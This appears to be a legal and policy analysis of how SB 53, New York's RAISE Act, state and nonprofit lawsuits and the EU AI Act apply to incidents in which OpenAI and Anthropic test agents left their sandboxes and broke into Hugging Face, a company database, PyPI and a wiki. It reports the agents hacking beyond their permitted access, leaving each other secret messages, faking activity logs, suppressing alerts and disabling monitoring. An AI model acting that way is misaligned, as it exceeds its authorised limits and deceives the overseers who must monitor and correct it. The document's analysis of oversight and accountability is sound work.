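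Cal OES is clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, because the attack injured nobody and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. The fourth kind, which concerns deception, is a closer call. The law excludes only tests designed to bring out deception, and ExploitGym measured hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI's better argument is that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement on which the company has a lot of leeway.

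A later case fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI may have reported it to Cal OES, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check.

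California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The accusation concerned OpenAI's own safety commitments. A failure to follow a published framework is probably a more promising basis for a case over the summer's break-ins than a missing incident report, because it does not require that anyone was hurt.

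### Proposals to change SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, because the bill would have made some failures of control reportable before anyone was injured. The audits might have mattered more. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but the researchers had to agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A legally required auditor would have been in a stronger position to ask about both.

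OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, but on 21 August it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack and Claude's entry into a company's database, but probably not the agents' edits on the DseWiki programming wiki, whose pages were public.

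The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and there is no sign that lawmakers adopted it in time. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, which will give lawmakers an early chance to reconsider the threshold.

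### New York's RAISE Act

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 break-ins. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended version uses much of SB 53's wording. The main differences are in enforcement. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers.

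New York's shorter deadline would help only if an incident met the law's definition. The amended definition closely resembles California's, so a company could have an incident in 2027 like the attack on Hugging Face and still conclude that it didn't have to report it to New York.

### California's proposed off-switch

On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to study stronger oversight of AI companies, including an emergency "kill switch" for the most capable models. The order did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Five days later he appointed four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. They were also to consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts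 to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

Newsom published his recommendations on 19 November. They would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system the officials considered dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The legislature would have to pass a law before officials could force a company to comply.

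A switch would probably have done little in July. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and briefly did in early July, but it did not understand what its agents were doing. State officials would have known even less, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell them. The inspectors would have had a better chance of noticing if they could see the alerts and had the authority to pass them on.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

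In July 2025, Congress rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to a statement from the California Attorney General's Office. The Federal Communications Commission then opened an inquiry into whether it could override such laws. California's attorney general and 23 others objected in December (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

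None of this appears to have displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress was still deadlocked over a national AI law in August, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, expected progress in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives. A federal law overriding state AI rules would directly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would be less of a threat to lawsuits under general laws on hacking or unfair business practices, unless Congress wrote it very broadly.

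### The nonprofit's lawsuit

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Section 502 of California's Penal Code forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing someone or something else to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI did this to Hugging Face through its agents, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the law's term for code such as a virus.

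Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot use a defence it could be expected to raise, that the agents acted on their own. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

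The suit still has two serious weaknesses. One is that LASST must prove OpenAI acted "knowingly". The Civil Code removes a defence, but LASST must still prove every part of its claim, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The best evidence is probably the warnings OpenAI's staff had from late May onwards. These might persuade a court that OpenAI knew its agents could get out, but that is not quite the same as knowing they were breaking into another company.

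The other weakness is that LASST brought the suit, not Hugging Face. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a damaged computer sue. Anyone else would normally have to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property itself. The Civil Code section also concerns harm to the plaintiff. A judge could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the hacking law. Hugging Face could avoid this problem by suing in its own name.

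LASST is asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has a stronger position than LASST, because the state can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost any money. By September his office was formally investigating the attack, and around the end of the month it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court.

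The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable once OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI. The state also considers OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models under strict control misleading. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law also forbids business practices that break other laws.

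The deception claim looks easier to prove, since the state can compare OpenAI's public promises with its internal records. For the nuisance claim, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a considerable number of people. California has won a large nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but that paint was in many homes. OpenAI's agents are known to have broken into far fewer systems, so the state will have to rely more on the risk of future attacks.

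Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he is challenging. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total could be large because a court might count each person who saw or heard a misleading statement as a separate violation.

The complaint also revealed that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public list had 19 cases in mid-October. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but the gap suggests that most of the incidents were still not public. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

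OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI had already announced in August that it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). These changes may help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary, but they do not address the claim that it misled people before July.

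In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released". OpenAI never put it on the market, which matters for the EU case.

Eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October over consumer and child safety, not over agents breaking into computer systems. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, Boone reports. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits are easy to confuse with the inquiries into the break-ins because the FTC sent its demands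 to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day.

### How the EU requests compare

| Measure | Legal basis | Power to compel | Reach over internal testing | Maximum sanction | Public disclosure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU requests | AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission can fine a company for silence or a bad answer | Disputed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests and replies unpublished | Both companies have replied; formal proceedings expected |
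| FTC demands | FTC Act, sections 5 and 20 | Only through a federal court | Yes, if relevant to unfair or deceptive practices | Usually no fine for a first breach; contempt for defying a court order | Demands and answers unpublished | No public step since 14 October |
| Federal model controls | Export law and the June executive order | Export licences are binding; early access is voluntary | Limited to who gets access, not how a company runs its tests | For wilful export breaches, $1 million and 20 years in prison | Early-access framework unpublished | Anthropic's two models back since 1 July |
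| SB 53 | California statute in force since January 2026 | Companies must report the incidents that qualify | Partial: risk summaries on internal use, but few test incidents qualify | $1 million per violation | Safety frameworks public, incident reports confidential | No known penalty over the break-ins |
| LASST's lawsuit | California's computer crime law | Court-ordered disclosure, if the case survives | Yes | Mainly a court order to change conduct | Complaint public | No known ruling |
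| California's lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Subpoenas and court-ordered disclosure | Yes | Court order, loss of profits and $2,500 per violation | Complaint public | Filed on 16 November |

The EU step carries stronger consequences for a company that answers badly than the American ones do. California says OpenAI gave it little beyond public material, and an agency in that position usually has to ask a judge for help. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer without going to court first. The EU also received incident reports from OpenAI on Hugging Face and DseWiki, whereas California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack.

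The EU is in a weaker position on testing because a company can argue that the AI Act does not apply before a model is on the market. The FTC, LASST and Bonta do not need to show that OpenAI had released the prototype. The EU has also disclosed less. Bonta filed a public complaint about seven weeks after his subpoena, and the complaint cited more than 80 incidents. The AI Office also asked for every such incident, so it may have the same figure or a fuller list, but it has published neither. The Commerce Department acted fastest, using export controls in June, but its concern was foreign access to Anthropic's models rather than the safety of tests.

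These measures cannot be ranked by how much they have revealed or changed. The replies to the AI Office and the FTC are secret, so OpenAI may have been more open with Brussels than with California, or equally guarded. The maximum sanctions are also hard to compare, because a court order to redesign its tests could cost OpenAI more than a fine. The company announced its main safety changes in August, before either lawsuit and before the AI Office asked about the break-ins, so none of these measures can have had much influence on those changes.

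## Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The AI Act does not apply to tests a company runs before placing a model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running tests when their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so they can argue that the Act does not cover the break-ins. The Commission disagrees. One of its officials argues that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, while people who spoke to Bloomberg described a narrower case based on poor risk assessment. No court has ruled on the dispute. The companies' defence is good for models they never released, but much weaker for any model that European customers could already use.

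### The research exemption and Scannell's objection

Article 2(8) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that has never left the laboratory therefore seems to be outside the Act, both because the testing is exempt and because the model does not legally count as a general-purpose model, which means it cannot be a systemic-risk model either.

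A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges for it. Putting into service applies to AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

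The Act's recitals, which explain its aims and help courts interpret it, give the companies more support. *Recital 25*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the Act "should not undermine research and development activity", and it extends the exemption to research aimed at making a product. Under recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should apply once a provider has placed the models on the market. The European Commission's published answers about the Act also list pre-release research, development and prototyping among the exemptions.

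Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as the company putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he said lawmakers "never envisaged" such escapes.

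His objection is strong. The escape was not a supply, since OpenAI did not offer its prototype to Hugging Face or to anyone in Europe, and breaking into Hugging Face was not the agents' intended purpose. Lawmakers excluded testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but they did not exclude accidents. Courts are also usually wary of broadly interpreting a law that carries large fines, because companies must be able to tell in advance what it forbids. Escapes would still be regulated under the exemption, since Article 2(8) requires researchers to follow other EU law, such as the rules on personal data.

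Lawmakers left the exemption unchanged when they adopted the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July, the day OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet. The attack on Hugging Face was not yet public, so a court can infer little from this about what lawmakers would want now, but it has to apply the text they adopted.

Other lawyers are less certain than Scannell. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer has not released. He describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment when a company supplies something, so it fits awkwardly with a model that has never formally entered the market but has affected real systems. Before the break-ins, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (April 2025) had already listed the Act's relevance during development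 and the limits of the research exemption among the points companies were struggling to interpret.

### The Commission's escape argument

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model leaves its test environment and has "an impact on the EU market". The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

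The argument makes sense as policy because the exemption exists to protect research, and researchers do not need to break into other people's servers. The Commission could argue that the agents' activity no longer legally counted as testing once they left the sandbox.

Even if a court agreed, losing the exemption would not by itself bring a model under the Act. Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act covers, refers to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market and does not mention models that merely have an effect there. The Act does refer to a significant impact on the EU market, but in its definition of systemic risk, which helps determine how heavy a provider's duties are once the Act applies.

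Another part of Article 2(1) might apply, since it covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their AI system's output, which includes decisions as well as text. The commands that OpenAI's agents ran could perhaps count as output, but Hugging Face did not use them in any normal sense. A second problem is that this provision concerns AI systems, whereas the duties in Article 55 concern models.

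EU competition law offers a partial precedent, because it lets the Commission act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. But that principle determines where a law applies, and does not make conduct a breach if lawmakers have excluded it from the law.

The virus comparison has a similar weakness. The EU deals with laboratory leaks through a directive on work with genetically modified micro-organisms in closed facilities, which is separate from its rules on selling medicines. The directive covers what happens inside the laboratory and requires users to report accidents. The AI Act has no equivalent section on laboratory safety, and the Commission is trying to get much the same result from a law about products.

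The Commission holds that OpenAI should have reported its agents' May activity on RubyGems, so it evidently believes that the reporting duty can apply to a test that goes wrong. OpenAI may agree, since it filed reports about Hugging Face and the German-language wiki, but a cautious company could also file without accepting that it had to, because a report is a small burden compared with a possible fine.

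The official's remark is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement to Soares that risk duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. The official may have been describing what the Commission chooses to enforce rather than what the law requires. Even so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's lawyers will probably quote the promise not to enforce during testing.

### Testing in real-world conditions

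The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins may not count as such testing, even though the agents were acting on real servers, because the Act defines it narrowly as temporarily trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on healthmanagement.org, adds that these tests involve human participants and need prior approval from the authorities.

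OpenAI designed its test to run in a sandbox and measure how well its models could hack. Anthropic's tests are slightly closer to the definition of a real-world test, because the machines were connected to the internet from the start. But Anthropic thought it was running a simulation, and it was not checking whether a product complied with the Act. The detailed rules on real-world tests also concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models.

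Rather oddly, a company that carefully tests a product on consenting participants has to follow the Act, while a company whose test accidentally reaches the internet may not have to. A court could interpret the exemption narrowly for this reason, but it could hardly treat an accident as the kind of test that the Act expects companies to plan and register in advance.

### The failed-risk-assessment theory

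Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg instead said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. On this view, the companies would have breached the Act by preparing poorly, and the break-ins would be evidence of that. The Commission would not need to claim that an escape places a model on the market.

This theory has better support in the text. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would be almost redundant if the duty began only at release and looked only forward. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model, including through adversarial testing, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The recital also refers to measures "along the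 entire model's lifecycle".

Article 52 also suggests that the Act covers some activity before a model's release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate how much computing power a large training run will use before the run begins, so it may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

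Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. Anything the company later builds from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. The company must assess systemic risks continuously during the lifecycle, with more thorough checks before important decisions. Turning off a model's safeguards and giving it hacking tasks would seem to be such a decision.

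The companies can still reconcile Article 55(1)(b) with the research exemption. They could accept that a company that sells a model must deal with the risks of developing it, but argue that a company that never sells the model is not its provider and has no such duty. This reading is sensible because it gives both provisions some effect. It also fits the guidelines, which ask companies to notify the Commission of models they are training "with a view to" placing them on the market. On this reading, the theory holds for commercial models but not for pure research models.

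The Commission would also have to show that the assessment was poor. A break-in does not prove this, because even a careful company can misjudge a risk. OpenAI looks more exposed because it resumed testing on 7 July after two alerts and a repair that did not hold. Anthropic told its model that it had no internet access but did not make sure that this was true.

Gori told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it. The failed-risk-assessment theory takes the second approach, which seems fairer to a company that took good precautions and was unlucky.

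### Internal use and scientific research

Before the break-ins, legal scholars had begun to examine the related question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that it often does, though he considers the question open. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and wrote the paper for a legal commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

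He argues that a company that lets its own staff in the EU use an AI system may have put that system into service, because the definition includes "own use". He adds that models are most useful internally when they have software tools and permissions, which makes them part of a system. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. He therefore thinks the research exemption covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external.

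An agent is a model with tools, so this reasoning could apply to the kind of technology involved in the break-ins. Pistillo also points out that exempting internal general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act could then apply to weaker AI tools that a company uses internally but not to its most capable and potentially most dangerous models.

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear how a court would interpret "in the Union". If only staff in San Francisco used a model, the definition of "putting into service" would not clearly apply. Running a hacking test is also different from giving employees a tool for their work. The argument that the Act applies is further weakened by its heavy reliance on recital 97, because a recital can help explain an article but cannot override it.

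Both sides can cite that recital. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", then restates that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used solely for research before release.

The European Commission's guidelines build on this passage. They list using a model for internal processes that "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union" as an example of placing it on the market. If OpenAI's agents exposed personal data of Hugging Face's European users, the Commission could argue that the test was such a process. The escape argument would then rest on guidelines the Commission published a year before the break-ins. But the example goes further than the recital supports.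 The recital describes when internal use is definitely exempt, which does not mean that all other internal use places a model on the market.

The companies might also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes AI models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion would help them more than the research exemption because it still applies after the model goes into service. But it is also narrower, because under recital 25 the Act still covers other AI systems even if somebody uses them for research.

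The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH distinguishes research aimed at products from scientific research, which is done under controlled conditions and in small quantities. He suggests that training models to demonstrate a particular kind of failure, or to help researchers understand how models work, would count as scientific research, but work to improve a company's products or training methods would not. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science is done on an enormous scale.

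OpenAI calls its July model a research prototype, but a model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was probably at least partly a step towards better products. The attack alone would not disqualify the model as scientific, because "controlled conditions" in the chemicals rules depend on the precautions a laboratory takes, which can fail.

### Which models were on the EU market

At least five models took part in the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Two were never for sale. For the others, the exact date when European customers first had access matters.

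| Model | What it did | On the EU market at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research prototype | Carried out most of the intrusion at Hugging Face | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Took part in the same attack | Unclear; release began in late June with a few American companies |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Got into a company's database | Probably, if the runs came after its release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI | Unclear; Anthropic first released it to selected partners |
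| Anthropic's internal research model | Entered a company's application | No |

A limited release can be enough to put a model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model also counts as being on the market once another company sells a product in the EU that contains it, unless the model's developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use there. If one of the American companies with early access to GPT-5.6 was offering Europeans a product based on it by 8 July, the research exemption may already have ended for that model. The same would apply to Mythos 5 and Anthropic's partners.

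The AI Office asked the two companies whether the break-ins affected the EU, but the dates on which European customers gained access to each model may matter more. The Office can find those dates in contracts and access records.

### An unreleased model that escapes

OpenAI's prototype is the clearest example, and the company has a strong case that the Act does not cover it. OpenAI never supplied the model to anyone in the EU, so the research exemption applies on its ordinary meaning. A court could accept the argument that the escape brought the model under the Act only by treating an effect on the market as a release. The theory that OpenAI failed to assess the model's risks conflicts with the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company is still using for research.

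The Commission may have its best chance of applying the AI Act to the prototype if OpenAI made it from the same large pre-training run as a model on sale in Europe. Under the guidelines, the two would count as one model, and OpenAI would owe the full set of duties for the prototype. OpenAI has said that the prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but similar size does not show that they share a pre-training run.

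Internal use might also bring the prototype under the Act. A few OpenAI staff used it, and Pistillo's argument would apply if any of them did ordinary work with it in the EU. That use could matter more legally than an attack by hundreds of agents, because the Act's definitions depend on supply and use rather than damage.

If OpenAI notified the Commission of the prototype as a systemic-risk model, the company would find it harder to argue later that the Act didn't cover it.

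### A model already on sale in the EU that escapes in a test

The companies' defence is much weaker if European customers can already use the model being tested, because the research exemption covers testing "prior to" release. Scannell's objection concerns development, so it is also much weaker in this case. The Commission would not need the escape argument, because Article 55 would apply directly.

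Article 55 requires companies to run adversarial tests on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it would be strange if the Act required these tests without requiring companies to run them safely. Claude Opus 4.7 is probably such a model, and GPT-5.6 Sol may be one too.

A company could reply that it was testing a different model. OpenAI had removed the safeguards from the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in its July tests, so they were not the product that customers use. This argument fails under the guidelines, which treat every stage of development from one pre-training run as the same model. A court might be less strict, because most people would call it development when a company trains a released model further to create a successor. If all of that work counted as testing the old product, companies that keep improving their models would have little of the exemption left.

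The attack on Hugging Face involved both a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the prototype. The Commission could avoid the hardest legal questions by limiting its case to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack. OpenAI would then probably stress that the prototype did most of the damage.

### An escape that harms nobody in the EU

In August, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications to the US State Department. If this affected only American officials, it had no impact on the EU market, and the escape argument fails by its own standard. The same may be true of some of Anthropic's earlier break-ins, depending on where the three organisations and their customers are.

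The theory that the provider failed to assess risk properly does not depend on where the harm occurred. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones. If a commercial model breaks into an American company, it could probably break into a European one, so the incident can be evidence that the provider underestimated a risk to Europe. But the Commission would have to show that the risk could spread at scale in the EU, and a single mild incident abroad would be weak evidence of that.

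The duty to report incidents is less clear. It mostly depends on actual harm, but the European Commission considers that it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure, including a model copying its own parameters out. By that standard, OpenAI may have had to report that agents took control of one of its research clusters in July, even if nobody outside the company was harmed. This would apply only if the Act covered at least one of the models involved.

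If an unreleased model escapes and harms nobody in the EU, the Act almost certainly does not apply. The Commission could learn from such a case, but it would have little basis for punishing anyone.

### Conduct before 2 August 2026

The attack on Hugging Face ended in mid-July, and Anthropic's first three cases had ended by the time it reported them on 30 July. Article 101, the basis for fines, did not apply until 2 August, so the Commission probably cannot fine a company for a breach that ended before then.

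The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, and EU courts have extended this principle to competition fines. No fine applied in July. The Commission could answer that the Act had been public since 2024, so the companies knew about both the duties and the coming fines. The companies did have warning, but lawmakers postponed the fines as well as the powers to investigate. The Commission would struggle to persuade a court that the delay had no effect on what companies could be punished for.

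The Commission's guidelines support the companies here. They state that the duties were binding during the first year but that the Commission could not yet enforce them. From 2 August 2026, it would fine providers who were "not fully compliant on that date". The natural reading is that fines are for breaches that still existed in August.

Some breaches may well have continued after the July break-ins, because a poor risk assessment remains poor until the company corrects it. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept testing in August with the same weak precautions, the Commission could fine it for the period from 2 August and use the July events as evidence that it knew of the danger. OpenAI announced security changes in August, so its period of breach may have been short, which would probably reduce the fine.

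A missing incident report is a simpler example. The Commission said in September that OpenAI still had not reported the RubyGems activity from May. If the Act required a report, OpenAI was still failing to submit one after the power to fine began. OpenAI could argue that the breach was complete when the deadline passed in the spring or summer, but a duty to report would mean little if it lapsed once a company missed the deadline.

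The Commission can also look at newer incidents. Anthropic's visa applications in August and the OpenAI model's attempt on 6 October to upload fraudulent reports raise fewer timing problems. But both had milder consequences than the attack on Hugging Face, and the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the models.

The date matters less for preventive measures. The Commission could rely on older events to justify an order to secure test environments, because the order would be meant to prevent harm rather than to punish what happened in July.

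### What a court would have to decide

The companies could challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Depending on how the Commission builds its case, judges might have to decide:

1. **What counts as one model.** If everything from one pre-training run is the same model, a company's unreleased versions may lose the exemption when it sells one of them.
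2. **When testing stops.** Judges would have to say whether agents that have left a sandbox are still part of a test and, if they are not, what brings their model within Article 2(1).
3. **What "development" means in Article 55(1)(b).** The duty could cover every powerful model from the start of training, or only models that a company sells or plans to sell.
4. **Whether internal use can place a model on the market.** This would matter most for OpenAI's prototype.
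5. **Whether the breach continued after 2 August 2026.** If it did not, a fine would probably fail even if the Commission won on everything else.

EU courts consider a law's wording, context and purpose together. Judges would probably be reluctant to ignore the word "development" in Article 55, and equally reluctant to interpret the research exemption so narrowly that it never applies. The most likely compromise is that a company must manage the risks of developing any model it sells or is preparing to sell, while models it keeps purely for research stay outside the Act.

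Under that compromise, the Commission could pursue Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.7 and perhaps OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act would probably not cover OpenAI's prototype unless it shared a pre-training run with a commercial model. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a company should be able to avoid the EU's safety duties by keeping a powerful model off the market.

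## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for providers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers how companies develop and test models as well as how they sell them, so it gives the AI Office a detailed standard for judging the tests that led to the break-ins. However, because the code is voluntary, it cannot extend the AI Act to models the Act doesn't cover. Both companies seem to have told the Commission about their main incidents within days. OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack is much harder to reconcile with the code.

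### How the Code works

Independent experts drafted the Code over several rounds of comments from AI companies and civil society groups. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models and corresponds to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act.

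The Commission could find that a company has broken the AI Act even if it followed the Code, though this would be awkward after the Commission called the Code adequate. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, but only the standard would create a legal presumption that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that following the Code already creates this presumption. That overstates the law, though it may be close to how the Commission will behave in practice.

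The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act, not for breaking the Code alone. A signatory that misses a commitment in the Code loses the easiest way to show that it complies with the Act and has to find another. November's open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, called for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code, though strictly speaking the Commission can enforce only the Act.

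The Commission does not appear to have revised the Code since 2025. In September 2026 it was still offering the July 2025 text, and in December Mätzler described the same three chapters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Code is due for review at least every two years, and signatories would have to sign an updated version again and may withdraw. The Commission therefore cannot respond to the break-ins by holding OpenAI and Anthropic to new, tougher commitments under the Code without their agreement.

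### Who signed

The Commission lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that signed the whole Code, along with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it follows the transparency and copyright rules. It criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to the news site TechInformed. Meta signed none of it, saying the Code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path".

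Meta still has to comply with Article 55 if it provides a systemic-risk model, and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. One of Meta's models also reached the internet during a test, so the AI Office may judge similar failures in two ways. The office can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct with the commitments they signed, but it would first have to work out what standard Meta had set for itself.

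Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies that don't sign do have to do more to show that they comply, but Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline.

### The commitments closest to the break-ins

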